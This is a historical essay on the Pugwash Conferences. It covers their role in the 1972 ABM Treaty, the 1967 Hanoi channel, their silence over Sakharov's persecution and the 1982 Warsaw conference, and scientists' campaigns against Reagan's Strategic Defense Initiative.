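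### Missile defence and the treaty of 1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The study group's American members argued in Moscow that defences lead to more missiles. American scientists also worried that defences would give each government a reason to strike first if it thought war was coming. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200. The defence makes little difference to a full attack, because 800 warheads still get through. But if one side strikes first and each of those 800 warheads destroys one on the ground, the other side has only 200 left to fire back, and the attacker's defence can stop all of them.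 Real defences never worked nearly so well, but a government might have feared that the other side's would.

In the 2022 case study *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani breaks the claim that the conferences influenced the treaty into four steps: American scientists came to believe that missile defences were dangerous, they persuaded influential Soviet scientists, those scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits as a result. Rani relies heavily on Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* but checks each step separately, and is more doubtful than Evangelista about the last one.

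The evidence for persuasion is good. Soviet participants did not at first accept that each side should leave itself open to retaliation. Their military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, and a defence against the weakened American retaliation would look attractive to a general with such a plan. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation, presumably Mikhail Millionshchikov, was deeply sceptical of the American case. Later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans, he was sympathetic. Two American scientists who met him before and after the change thought the meetings had caused it. They were not neutral, since they had been trying to persuade him, but they were in a good position to notice.

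Millionshchikov could have read the same arguments in American journals. Rani thinks they would have been less convincing there, because the articles discussed American interests, while at a meeting Millionshchikov could ask why limits would be good for the Soviet Union and return with objections a few months later. The conferences alone gave too little time for this, so they mattered partly because people who met there could arrange to talk elsewhere.

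The argument's path from the scientists to the Soviet leadership is harder to follow. Several scientists had the opportunity to pass it on, because they knew Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, or the prime minister, or sat on the bodies that advised them. At a conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against it, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. Officials also heard the American case directly at the study group's meeting that December. But Rani finds very little evidence that any scientist appealed directly to the leaders, though Soviet records on this subject are so incomplete that such an appeal could easily have gone unrecorded.

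In his 1972 memorandum to the Soviet Academy, which Evangelista quotes, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with leading to six agreements: the test ban, the missile defence treaty, the treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, on biological weapons and on weapons on the seabed, and the first limits on offensive missiles. These were most of the important arms agreements of the previous decade, and he had a reason to overstate Pugwash's role because the memorandum was meant to keep his funding. His account of how Pugwash worked is more modest and more believable. He wrote that its participants knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform" the government bodies that dealt with them.

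By the time of the negotiations, Soviet officials were using the Americans' strategic arguments in public and in private. Evangelista takes this as further evidence that someone had taught the arguments to the leadership. Rani points out that the Soviets may have used American language just to show they were willing to negotiate, and could have learned it from American officials.

The Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted an agreement with Washington, the arms race was expensive, and the two countries' forces had become roughly equal. If their technical advisers had told them that missile defences would not work, they would have lost almost nothing by giving the defences up. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Either the leaders thought defences were useless and would have accepted limits anyway, or some of them still had hopes for the technology and the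 scientists' warnings were decisive.

Rani nevertheless calls the treaty proof that unofficial diplomacy can have "very large effects". One reader of the study observed that a policy the leaders were already inclined to support is weak evidence of decisive influence. Rani told another reader that the Pugwash discussions had probably not been necessary for the treaty but had made a very significant contribution to it. If the two explanations are equally likely, "may have made" would be more accurate.

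Kubbig is much more confident. He drew on sources that nobody had studied systematically before, and he credits the Americans in Pugwash and the study group with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". The Soviet Union was enthusiastic about missile defence in the early 1960s, and in 1972 it signed a treaty banning almost all of it. But this change may have had other causes too, besides the years of persuasion, and much of the testimony comes from the persuaders themselves.

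Some later evidence suggests that the argument had a lasting effect. In the 1980s, when the American government wanted a large missile defence, the physicist Evgenii Velikhov told Frank von Hippel that Soviet scientists would now try to convince the Americans. Von Hippel describes this in Physics Today as a dialogue "with the roles reversed".

The treaty itself may have done less than its supporters hoped. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full attack by the other. Rani thinks the main benefit was political, because the two governments had shown that they could reach an agreement and now at least claimed to think about deterrence in the same way.

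### A message to Hanoi, 1967

Kissinger had come to Pugwash as one of the military specialists Pauling objected to. In June 1967 he discussed Vietnam with other Pugwash participants in Paris, and they looked for a way to get the United States and North Vietnam talking. Herbert Marcovitch, a French microbiologist, offered to go to Hanoi. He took Raymond Aubrac, a former French Resistance leader who knew Ho Chi Minh well because Ho had stayed at his house in 1946. Kissinger, who was advising the State Department, told Washington about the plan.

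The two Frenchmen reached Hanoi in July and saw Ho and Pham Van Dong, the prime minister. In August Kissinger gave them an American proposal. The United States would stop bombing the North if this would lead promptly to productive talks, and it would assume that Hanoi would not take military advantage of the pause. Hanoi refused to let the pair return while the bombing continued, so they delivered messages to its representative in Paris instead. President Johnson announced much the same terms in a speech at San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September. The exchange ended in October without leading to talks.

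American officials supervised the exchange and kept the messages, so historians can reconstruct the outline of this episode from written records. Historians know less about what the North Vietnamese leaders intended. They may have wanted to explore the offer, or they may have hoped for a pause in the bombing without conceding anything in return. American planes also struck targets around Hanoi as the proposal was going out, which probably made it look less sincere.

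Pugwash did help to establish links between the United States and Vietnam, as Rotblat's biographer Underwood writes, but Underwood is much too generous in giving Rotblat the credit for this and for the test ban, the missile defence treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The contact with Hanoi worked for a time because Aubrac was Ho's friend and Kissinger had access to Washington. Pugwash had brought Kissinger and Marcovitch together, and without it Washington would have had to find a different route.

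The episode also suggests the leaders were right to keep inviting people like Kissinger. An eminent chemist who spoke out against the war would have been more welcome in Hanoi, but Washington would not have trusted him with a proposal.

Pugwash was less discreet about Vietnam the next year. Its September 1968 conference in Nice called for the complete withdrawal of American forces as a "necessary condition for the establishment of peace". A report Doty wrote that year was harder to dismiss as Soviet propaganda, because it made a demand of each superpower: "End the Vietnam War. Get out of Czechoslovakia."

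### How much influence Pugwash had

Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) surveyed what historians had written about the organisation. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, produced the review with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know whether donors had ever helped to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, still includes the review in *History of Philanthropy*, a list of work it has commissioned.

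Open Philanthropy thought the review made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced international politics, above all through the treaties of 1963 and 1972. It was struck by how little this had cost. The $50,000 that the American group wanted for 1963 was worth about $410,000 in 2019 dollars. It also admitted that the review was not a detailed case study, and that a conference of top scientists would probably not struggle to raise such a sum today.

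Rubinson points to several obstacles: the conferences were private, the organisation was complicated, and it left no central archive. The non-attribution rule was probably another. A literature review can show that many authors credit Pugwash, but their accounts are less independent of each other than they look. Rotblat wrote much of the early history, later historians interviewed the same few participants, and the detailed case on missile defence comes largely from Evangelista's book.

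The scholars also describe different kinds of influence. The political scientist Emanuel Adler compared Pugwash to a "switchboard" that connected experts in different countries. In his account, American specialists developed the ideas behind the missile defence treaty at home, the US government adopted them, and they spread to the Soviet Union. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, whom Kraft and Sachse also quote, thinks Pugwash was important for "the generation of new ideas" that shaped policy. The black boxes fit Barth's description because scientists from both sides worked on them together, while missile defence fits Adler's better because the Americans arrived with the argument already made.

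Evangelista mainly asks why anyone in Moscow listened. Besides his paradox of state strength, he points to Soviet leaders' respect for scientists. Rubinson writes about Washington, where he sees influence peaking in 1963 and then falling under Johnson. The two accounts are easy to reconcile. In Kennedy's time, Pugwash worked mostly through Americans who had the president's attention. If it affected the 1972 treaty, it probably did so mostly through Soviet scientists, while the White House was ignoring the conferences.

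Some participants claimed little for the conferences. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and a regular at the meetings, wrote in October 1967 that they had "accomplished almost nothing", but that they had educated people, "some of whom are very important". Rotblat sounds proud where Garwin sounds disappointed, but he described the conferences in much the same way. In an interview in Spencer's *The impact of Pugwash*, he said that at first they largely served to educate Soviet and American scientists, and that the results were sometimes visible, as with missile defence, and sometimes didn't appear for a long time.

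Christiansen and Simonen (2025) also describe a "modest impact on world politics" and a comparatively large reputation. Their assessment is probably more accurate than Underwood's list of treaties. Even so, a modest influence on whether two countries build missile defences could be worth far more than $50,000 a year.

By 1972 the governments needed the scientists less. American and Soviet officials now met regularly to negotiate about missiles, as the study group had urged in Moscow. Feld said in 1981 that in those years Pugwash had "seemed less and less interesting, because there were a lot of channels for discussion".

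## Silence over Sakharov and persecuted Soviet scientists, 1973–1989

In 1973, the year after the missile defence treaty, the Soviet press attacked the physicist Andrei Sakharov, and a group of academicians signed a letter condemning him. They belonged to the Academy of Sciences, which ran the Soviet Pugwash group. Western scientists had to decide whether to keep discussing disarmament with the Academy and, if they did, whether to mention Sakharov.

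### Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky

Sakharov had worked for two decades in the Soviet weapons complex and was known as the father of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Few foreigners had heard of him before 1968, when his essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom reached the West. *Science et droits de l'homme* (Rhéaume, 1999), a thesis on Sakharov's foreign supporters, reports that many people in the West doubted he existed.

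Defending Sakharov in the Soviet Union was dangerous. *Sakharov*, extracts from his memoirs published in Time, describes what happened to two colleagues who did so in 1973. Valentin Turchin wrote an open letter supporting Sakharov and was demoted and then fired by the Institute of Applied Mathematics. The physicist Yuri Orlov defended Sakharov in a letter to Brezhnev and also lost his job.

In 1976 Orlov helped found a group in Moscow that recorded Soviet human rights violations. Two years later a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five of internal exile. In July 1978 another court convicted Anatoly Shcharansky, a computer specialist who had campaigned for the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate.

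The government left Sakharov free until January 1980, when he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. Officials then flew him to the city of Gorky without a trial, along with his wife, Elena Bonner. According to AIP's *Exile in Gorky 1980-1986*, they forbade him to leave the city, meet foreigners, or write to or telephone anyone abroad, even about physics. He stayed there for almost seven years.

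### Pugwash after the exile

Joseph Rotblat later defended Pugwash's record in two interviews, transcribed in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994). He said that the organisers had tried to bring Sakharov to meetings but the Soviet authorities would not let him come, and that "we protested when he was sent to Gorky". He did not say who protested, or to whom. He added that they stayed in touch with Sakharov by letter. Since the terms of the exile forbade this, the letters must have travelled by unofficial routes.

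If Pugwash did protest, its newsletter gave it little prominence. Martin Kaplan, who ran the Geneva office, opened the January 1980 issue with an editorial on keeping channels open "especially when official exchanges break down". He warned readers against the "hot emotionalism" he saw in the public, the press and some politicians. He did not mention Sakharov, but the issue may have gone to press before the news broke.

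The April issue is harder to excuse. Kaplan's editorial again left Sakharov out. A workshop in Geneva that month discussed setbacks to détente, and its report in the Pugwash newsletter included among them "events in South-West Asia", apparently meaning Afghanistan. One Egyptian participant wrote about Afghanistan by name, but set out the Soviet and Western explanations side by side. In the same issue, Rotblat congratulated Dorothy Hodgkin on her seventieth birthday and praised the few scientists with the courage to "stick out their necks" and speak out against injustice.

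Pugwash's leaders had a serious argument for keeping to arms control. In a paper for the April workshop, Rotblat and the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero wrote that negotiations had to continue even in a bad political climate. They argued that if one side gave up negotiations because of unrelated events, it would imply that arms control benefited only the other side. This is a good reason to keep talking to the Soviet Union about missiles, but it does not explain why nobody could complain about Sakharov at the same time.

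Soviet members sat on Pugwash's governing bodies, so a protest in its name would have needed their agreement or split the organisation. The Soviet group could hardly have agreed. Its chairman, Moisei Markov, came to both Geneva workshops that winter and spring with Vladimir Pavlichenko, the group's longtime interpreter, whom historians identify as a KGB man.

At a Pugwash meeting in 1973, Vasily Emelyanov, a former head of the Soviet atomic energy agency, convened a working group and signed its statement. A KGB man arrived late and more or less forced him to withdraw his name. Rotblat, who saw this happen, thought Emelyanov never got over the humiliation. He told the story three years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when telling it could no longer hurt Emelyanov or the conferences.

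But Pugwash did speak out on other matters. In late 1979, when NATO was preparing to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, the Geneva office supplied national groups with material to use with politicians and the press. The groups wanted NATO and the Warsaw Pact to stop modernising such weapons. Kaplan thought Pugwash might deserve some credit for making the Netherlands and Belgium hesitate. In 1981 the Pugwash Council publicly protested when Canada refused visas to two participants in that year's conference.

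The visa protest makes the reticence over Sakharov look worse. Even if human rights in general were outside Pugwash's subject, attendance at its own meetings was within it, and by Rotblat's account the Soviet government had kept Sakharov away for years. Canada was much easier to criticise, since nobody expected it to respond by stopping Canadians from coming to the next conference.

It is also unclear how many of Sakharov's accusers took part in Pugwash. Rotblat recalled that Pyotr Kapitsa had refused to sign the academicians' letter, but he did not say whether any of the signers had attended the conferences. Yevgeny Chazov, the Soviet leader of a separate movement of doctors against nuclear war, did sign a letter against Sakharov in September 1973. According to Chronicles, Western reporters asked him about it after the movement won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and he replied that he had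 not expected the questions to begin there.

### Warsaw, 1982

Pugwash had planned to celebrate its twenty-fifth anniversary with a conference in Warsaw. In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law and suppressed Solidarity, the independent trade union. The Pugwash Council discussed the problem at length in Corsica in early 1982, according to the Pugwash newsletter, and went ahead with the conference.

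Some people inside Pugwash evidently objected. The columnist Eric Breindel wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Pugwashing the Truth* (1995) that its governing Council rejected proposals to move the conference and to issue a statement dissociating Pugwash from the repression, but he did not name the people who made them. Breindel was hostile to Pugwash and wrongly thought it had always sided with Moscow. But he fairly compared these rejections with the Council's ten-point statement condemning Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor the year before the conference.

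The reactor was closer to Pugwash's usual business than a Polish trade union was. Still, the Council was holding its conference in Warsaw at the invitation of Polish hosts. The conference issued a declaration on the dangers of nuclear war, supported by 97 Nobel laureates, and the Polish government, which had recently locked up its opponents, could benefit by presenting itself as the host of an appeal for peace. Eight days after the conference ended, Poland's ambassador asked for the declaration to be circulated as an official document, according to the Committee on Disarmament's *Letter dated 8 September 1982 from the Permanent Representative* (1982).

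In a letter to the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson that September, Kaplan called the conference "a bruising but necessary affair" (Pugwash, 1982). He complained about a "malicious" article by Flora Lewis in the *New York Times*, and suggested that she was annoyed partly because someone had missed an appointment with her. He also asked Meselson to join a lunch with the American Pugwash committee, because he and "Bernie", presumably Bernard Feld, needed support. Kaplan may have been right about Lewis, but her annoyance over the appointment does not explain why he needed allies among the Americans.

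Sakharov also wrote to Pugwash that year, as he had in 1975. He meant the second letter for the anniversary gathering in Canada, but it never arrived there and reached the West only months later. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, quotes his main complaint, that the Soviet delegates were "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He wanted Pugwash to judge both superpowers by the same standards and to defend persecuted scientists.

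Sakharov's description of the delegates fits the written directives the party had been giving them since the 1950s, but it is too harsh on a few of them. Rotblat remembered Lev Artsimovich, Igor Tamm and Kapitsa as people who said what they thought at the conferences, whoever was listening. But Artsimovich and Tamm had been dead for about a decade by 1982, so Sakharov's account was probably more accurate for the delegates of that time than for earlier ones.

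### Protests and boycotts by other scientists

In 1973 the US National Academy of Sciences sent the Soviet Academy a warning about Sakharov, which the Soviets rejected, according to the headline of Physics Today's *Soviets reject National Academy warning on Sakharov* (1973). Sakharov valued the support. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, a collection of his writings from Gorky, he credits a forceful letter from Philip Handler, the US Academy's president. Rhéaume calls the outcome of the 1973 protests a costly and short-lived victory.

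Orlov's trial in 1978 brought many more scientists into the argument. The Harvard physicist Nicolaas Bloembergen was among those who cancelled visits to the Soviet Union. The Harvard Crimson reported his complaint that the Soviet Academy had kept "complete silence" about Orlov despite more than a year of messages from abroad. He wanted the Soviets to understand that exchanges would not continue unconditionally.

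When Shcharansky's trial opened in July 1978, twenty-six Nobel laureates sent a telegram of protest to the president of the Soviet Academy. JTA's *Nobel Winners, Including Lenin Prize Winner, Urge Shcharansky's Release* (1978) names Linus Pauling among them. Moscow could not easily dismiss Pauling as an enemy, because he held the Lenin Peace Prize and a US Senate subcommittee had once accused him of pro-Soviet bias. He had also largely given up on Pugwash by then and had no diplomatic channel to protect.

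A Berkeley group, later called Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky, organised the largest boycott. Before Sakharov's exile, it had collected pledges from 2,400 American scientists, including 40 per cent of Berkeley's physics and mathematics departments. According to JTA's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*, most promised to withhold all personal cooperation until the Soviets released Orlov and Shcharansky. Others were willing to continue existing exchanges but would not attend conferences in the Soviet Union and would oppose the transfer of advanced technology.

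The boycotters thought they had some leverage because the Soviet state wanted Western science for its industry and armed forces. According to Rhéaume, Sakharov agreed. But scientists found it hard to stay away from colleagues they liked and whose work they needed. In June 1979 Physics Today reported on a group of physicists who had broken off relations the year before. One of them, Leo Kadanoff of the University of Chicago, now favoured "normal scientific relations", though he still disliked many Soviet policies.

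Sakharov's exile revived the protests. Twenty-nine physicists at Harvard and fifty-six at MIT sent the Soviet Academy a telegram warning that exchanges would suffer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent*. Rhéaume writes that the exile made the idea of a boycott respectable even to national scientific societies that until recently had avoided any public protest.

The March 1980 Physics Today editorial *Let's not boycott Soviet physicists* argued against an official boycott by the American Physical Society. It pointed out that the society existed to spread knowledge of physics, and that Argentina, the Philippines and other countries also persecuted scientists. A boycott would also have cut off some of the Soviet scientists who most needed foreign friends.

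The Federation of American Scientists urged individual scientists to refuse ordinary exchanges until Sakharov regained his rights, but its statement explicitly exempted Pugwash. It thought talks about war could be even more important when the Cold War got worse. It also saw a use for having some scientists "go and complain" while others refused to attend and complained from home.

This was a sensible division of labour, and it came from people campaigning for Sakharov. It supports Pugwash's decision to keep meeting Soviet scientists in 1980. It gives less support to the tone of Kaplan's editorials, because the Federation expected complaints from the people who went.

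### The National Academy's two policies

In early 1980 a 17-member council of the National Academy voted to suspend all the Academy's bilateral programmes with the Soviet Union for six months. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Scientists toughen stance on Soviet 'rights' violations* lists four cancelled meetings: a March conference on fusion, and planning meetings on science policy, physics and experimental psychiatry. The Academy left individual scientists to decide whether to keep working with Soviet colleagues.

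The Academy kept some contact with Soviet scientists. Its members had already argued about a Scientific Forum in Hamburg, which governments had arranged under the Helsinki agreements. Handler exchanged letters about boycotting it with Turchin, who was by then in the United States. The Forum met anyway, soon after Sakharov's exile, and national delegates sent Brezhnev a telegram urging him to let Sakharov return. Their telegram is in the record of a hearing by the CSCE (1980), an American commission that monitored the agreements. The American delegate also raised the case in his closing address, but the Forum's final statement did not mention it.

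In the same year the Academy created a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which began meeting Soviet academicians in 1981 to discuss nuclear weapons. The Academy opened these talks while it was punishing the Soviet Academy over another issue.

The Soviet academicians came, which suggests that Pugwash's leaders worried too much about losing the channel. The Soviet government evidently wanted contact with influential American scientists enough to tolerate their protests. But the National Academy was in a stronger position than Pugwash. It had exchanges it could suspend and close ties to the American government, and it didn't need Soviet members to approve its statements. Its suspension of exchanges was also fairly mild.

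The comparison applies more fairly to Pugwash's national groups, or to Rotblat and Hodgkin speaking for themselves. The American or British group could have condemned Sakharov's exile without asking Markov. The Soviet government might have responded by keeping its scientists away from the next conference, but the Academy's experience suggests they would more likely have complained and still attended.

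The Academy's approach can hardly be said to have worked. Sakharov remained in Gorky for years after the suspension. In late 1981 he began a hunger strike to get his daughter-in-law permission to join her husband in the United States. Time's *Sakharov refuses food* reports that he wrote to Western scientists that "a wall of misunderstanding, indifference and passivity" had grown up around him. By then, nearly two years after the burst of protest, even most of the scientists who had signed telegrams had gone back to work.

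### Private appeals and Sakharov's release

Some Soviet scientists tried to help Sakharov privately. In 1980 Kapitsa wrote to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, on behalf of Sakharov and Orlov. Kapitsa's assistant recalls in *Pugwash and the Bomb* (Spencer, 2007) typing the letter, because Kapitsa did not trust the typist, and delivering it by hand. Dissidents wanted Kapitsa to speak out publicly, but he believed in approaching powerful people alone.

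Kapitsa had good reason to trust private letters. Under Stalin, his letters had helped to free the physicist Lev Landau after about a year in prison. But his letter to Andropov freed no one, and Sakharov did not know about it. Spencer thinks that Sakharov often misjudged colleagues like Kapitsa because he had never seen them argue with foreigners at Pugwash. That may be true, but Sakharov was in exile and could judge them only by what he heard, and they stayed silent in public.

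Vitaly Goldansky, a chemist who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was more successful, or had better timing. In *Vitaly Goldansky (led Soviet Pugwash), 1992* (Spencer, 1992), he recalls that, starting in about 1985, he and the physicist Roald Sagdeev wrote five or six drafts of a letter asking Gorbachev to bring Sakharov back to Moscow. Evgenii Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's science advisers, passed the drafts up and came back with requests for changes.

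Goldansky said the letters had to be in "Aesopian language". The Soviet leaders were afraid of seeming to give in to foreigners, so he had to argue that Sakharov's return would be good for the Soviet Union and only hint that world opinion required it. This supports the argument for private appeals, because a public demand could make it harder for the leaders to agree. But Goldansky was also relying on the public protests, because without them there would have been much less world opinion to hint at.

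In July 1986, at a scientists' meeting in Moscow that was not a Pugwash conference, the Canadian physicist Eric Fawcett proposed from the floor that the participants invite Sakharov from Gorky at once. Goldansky, who was chairing the session, called the idea interesting but said it was too late because the meeting ended the next day. Spencer told Rotblat in 1994 that Fawcett's remarks had prompted Goldansky to work for Sakharov's return. But by Goldansky's own account, the first drafts date from a year or more earlier.

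Gorbachev let Sakharov return that December. Shcharansky and Orlov had left the country earlier in the year. Rhéaume concludes that Western protests were crucial to Sakharov's release. He relied heavily on interviews with the protesters, who had reason to believe their protests mattered, and Goldansky had similar reason to remember his own letters. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with the West and the support of educated people at home. The protests probably made Sakharov's exile more politically damaging for Gorbachev, and Goldansky's letters gave him arguments to use with his colleagues.

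### What Sakharov wanted from dialogue

Sakharov never thought that scientists should stop discussing nuclear weapons with the other side. In *The Danger of Thermonuclear War* (Sakharov, 1983), an open letter to the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, he praised Drell's lectures on the danger of nuclear war and wrote that it had disturbed him for many years. He wanted nuclear disarmament, but he also worried about Soviet strength in conventional forces and large land-based missiles, and accepted that the West might have to build new missiles to get an agreement. Many Western members of Pugwash would have disagreed with him about that.

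Sakharov saw human rights as part of the problem of international security. He thought a government that could silence its own citizens was more dangerous to its neighbours, and he connected the closed nature of Soviet society to the invasion of Afghanistan and the repression in Poland. Pugwash's leaders could reasonably reply that they had to deal with the Soviet Union as it was, but if Sakharov was right, they were leaving out one of the causes of the danger they had met to discuss.

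Sakharov was more flexible about methods than some of his supporters, and thought quiet diplomacy and publicity could both help. In *The Responsibility of Scientists* (1981), he asked for "carefully thought out and organized actions" in defence of victims of repression, and said these would also strengthen the international scientific community. He did not expect every scientist in a totalitarian country to be as brave as Orlov.

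Ruth Adams, who had helped to run the first Pugwash conference, guessed in a 1995 interview with Spencer that Sakharov must have considered Pugwash "a compromise group". But Sakharov was willing to attend once he could. In 1989, the year he died, he told the Pugwash conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that nuclear reactors would be safer underground, which Rotblat remembered as a very strange idea.

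## Opposition to the Strategic Defense Initiative and standing with the Reagan administration, 1980–1995

In 1980, the year the Soviet government exiled Sakharov, the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives received a report that Soviet delegates were using the Pugwash conferences to spread propaganda. That February the committee held two days of hearings on Soviet forgeries and other deceptions, recorded in *Soviet covert action (the forgery offensive)* (1980). On the second day it released a CIA study of the subject, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style* (1980). Congress was then debating whether to give the CIA more freedom in its covert operations, so the agency could benefit from a frightening account of Soviet ones.

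The charge against Pugwash was true to a point, since the Soviet party had been giving Soviet delegates written instructions since the 1950s. But arguing for your government at a conference is very different from running the conference. The Reagan administration later made a similar distinction in *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), a report by a group that included the State Department, the CIA and the Pentagon. It defines propaganda as information that reflects a government's point of view, and "active measures" as deceptive operations, such as the use of front groups. By these definitions, a Soviet delegate who argued Moscow's case at Pugwash was making propaganda, though he came closer to deception if he also insisted that he spoke only for himself.

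A House report that February put Soviet subsidies to front organisations at more than $63 million in 1979, including $50 million for the World Peace Council. By comparison, the Soviet Academy provided $3,000 for Pugwash in 1964.

The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly made a much broader accusation early in Reagan's presidency. In *The Pugwash Connection*, she called the conferences one of the "cleverest fountainheads of disarmament propaganda" and warned the new president that their supporters would press him to reopen arms talks. She wrongly claimed that Pugwash wanted only the United States to disarm, and she misdated the first conference to 1954. She advised Reagan to rely on Edward Rowny, a retired general who did join the administration.

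### Reagan's missile defence and the case against it

Pugwash was worried about missile defence before Reagan proposed his programme. In 1981 the Pugwash Council complained of "ominous suggestions" that governments might rescind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. The programme was meant to develop a missile defence based partly in space. Reagan said it would make Soviet missiles "impotent and obsolete" and offered to share the technology with Moscow.

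The planners wanted several layers of defence, each able to catch missiles that the previous one had missed. They were studying lasers and other weapons that might work from orbit. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* that Reagan saw no conflict between SDI and his wish for nuclear disarmament. Reagan's officials later described a more modest system that would let some missiles through but still strengthen deterrence.

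A long-range missile is easiest to find while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, three speeches he gave in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov pointed out that the Soviet Union could shorten this phase by using solid-fuel missiles with lighter warheads. The Americans would then need far more space stations to have enough within range at the right moment. The Soviets could also attack the stations with space mines, or fire cruise missiles, which the Strategic Defense Initiative would do little to stop.

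Decoys were another cheap way to counter missile defences. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender has to tell them apart or shoot at both. Sakharov thought that more decoys, more warheads and some jamming could overcome any missile defence. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

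The physicist Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet Space Research Institute, argued in *Pravda* in November 1985 that even a 99 per cent effective shield would be useless, because the remaining one per cent of the nuclear arsenal could paralyse civilisation. If an attacker fired 10,000 warheads, such a shield would let through 100. The article appears in JPRS (1986), a US government translation of Soviet news reports.

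Computer scientists also objected that the software would have to track thousands of objects and direct the weapons within minutes, and that it would have to work the first time. Engineers could run simulations, but they could not test the whole system against a real Soviet attack. In late 1985 an assistant professor at Berkeley circulated a petition, which survives as *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. It calls SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise" and says that no defence could be reliable enough to protect the American population against a Soviet first strike.

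Critics seemed to say both that SDI would not work and that it was dangerous. Both could be true if governments have to prepare for the possibility that the other side's defence will work a little, as the Pugwash Executive Committee argued in December 1984. The committee saw no prospect "for decades (at least)" of protecting whole societies from nuclear attack, but thought that merely pursuing the technology would wreck existing treaties and lead both sides to build more missiles as insurance.

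Some critics also revived the old worry that even a weak shield could encourage a first strike, because it could stop a weakened retaliation. Sagdeev suggested that the Americans could use the space weapons to attack. Sakharov disagreed with the shield argument. He thought that retaliation would not necessarily be much weaker, and that nearly all the flaws that made the system useless against a first strike would make it useless against retaliation too. Some other opponents were less consistent and described SDI as both hopeless and formidable.

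### Four campaigns

Scientists who opposed SDI did not all belong to one movement, though the Soviet press sometimes wrote as if they did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group, openly campaigned against the programme, which Reagan expected to cost $26 billion over five years. In May 1985 it published an appeal against SDI by more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985), the appeal asked both superpowers to give up such defences. Richard Garwin, a regular at Pugwash, helped present it.

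University scientists could oppose SDI more directly, because the programme needed researchers. In the autumn of 1985 they began signing pledges not to work on it. The Soviet news agency TASS listed Cornell, Chicago, Illinois, Ohio State, Caltech and MIT as centres of the campaign, and named Hans Bethe among ten Nobel laureates who had signed. Signing a pledge was a greater sacrifice than signing an appeal, at least for people whose field might have attracted SDI money.

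Other academics protested without promising to refuse anything. The New York Review of Books printed a statement in which members of Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory expressed "personal concern" and questioned the programme's technical and strategic assumptions. They were careful to speak for themselves and not their employers, much as participants did at Pugwash.

Evgenii Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, organised the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat soon after Reagan's speech. The committee was part of the Academy, so the state it advised also controlled it. In an open letter, the committee asked American scientists whether they still opposed missile defences. Jeremy Stone and Frank von Hippel, who led the Federation of American Scientists, replied that they wanted the ABM Treaty "strengthened rather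 than weakened".

Velikhov's committee was useful Soviet propaganda, but it also advised its own government. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), a first-hand account, describes several studies that Sagdeev led for the committee. The studies recommended that the Soviet Union prepare much cheaper countermeasures instead of copying SDI. This advice was unwelcome to some in the Soviet missile industry, where one boss had proposed putting interceptors in orbit shortly before Reagan did.

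Velikhov was less forthcoming in public. He told *Moscow News* in late 1985 that no Soviet laser research was aimed at anti-missile weapons in space, and that a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan only tracked objects. The Pentagon considered the site part of a Soviet SDI, but American visitors, including von Hippel, found only low-powered lasers there in 1989, so Velikhov was right about the site. But he did not mention the proposals for Soviet space defences that he had been asked to review.

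### What Pugwash said

Pugwash's Geneva workshop of December 1984 had 35 participants, including the Norwegian general who directed NATO's International Military Staff, an American navy captain from the same staff, and Vladimir Pavlichenko of the Soviet group. As before, the Executive Committee alone wrote the public statement, which attacked space weapons, and said that it did not represent a consensus of the participants. The press conference the next day drew more journalists than usual.

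John Holdren, an American physicist who attended, defended this arrangement in the newsletter. He wrote that participants spent about half their time on basic principles, regardless of the agenda, and that the statements then conveyed these principles to officials and the public. His account suggests that the workshops were partly meant to produce public statements, so a NATO officer must have found it harder to think of a workshop as simply a private conversation.

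In June 1987 another workshop in Geneva discussed the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration was claiming that the treaty allowed the development and testing of space-based defences, a reading known as the broad interpretation. Pugwash's background papers included a speech by Paul Nitze, the president's arms control adviser, so participants could read the administration's argument. The Pugwash newsletter listed no serving American official among the participants, though a colonel-general from the Soviet General Staff attended.

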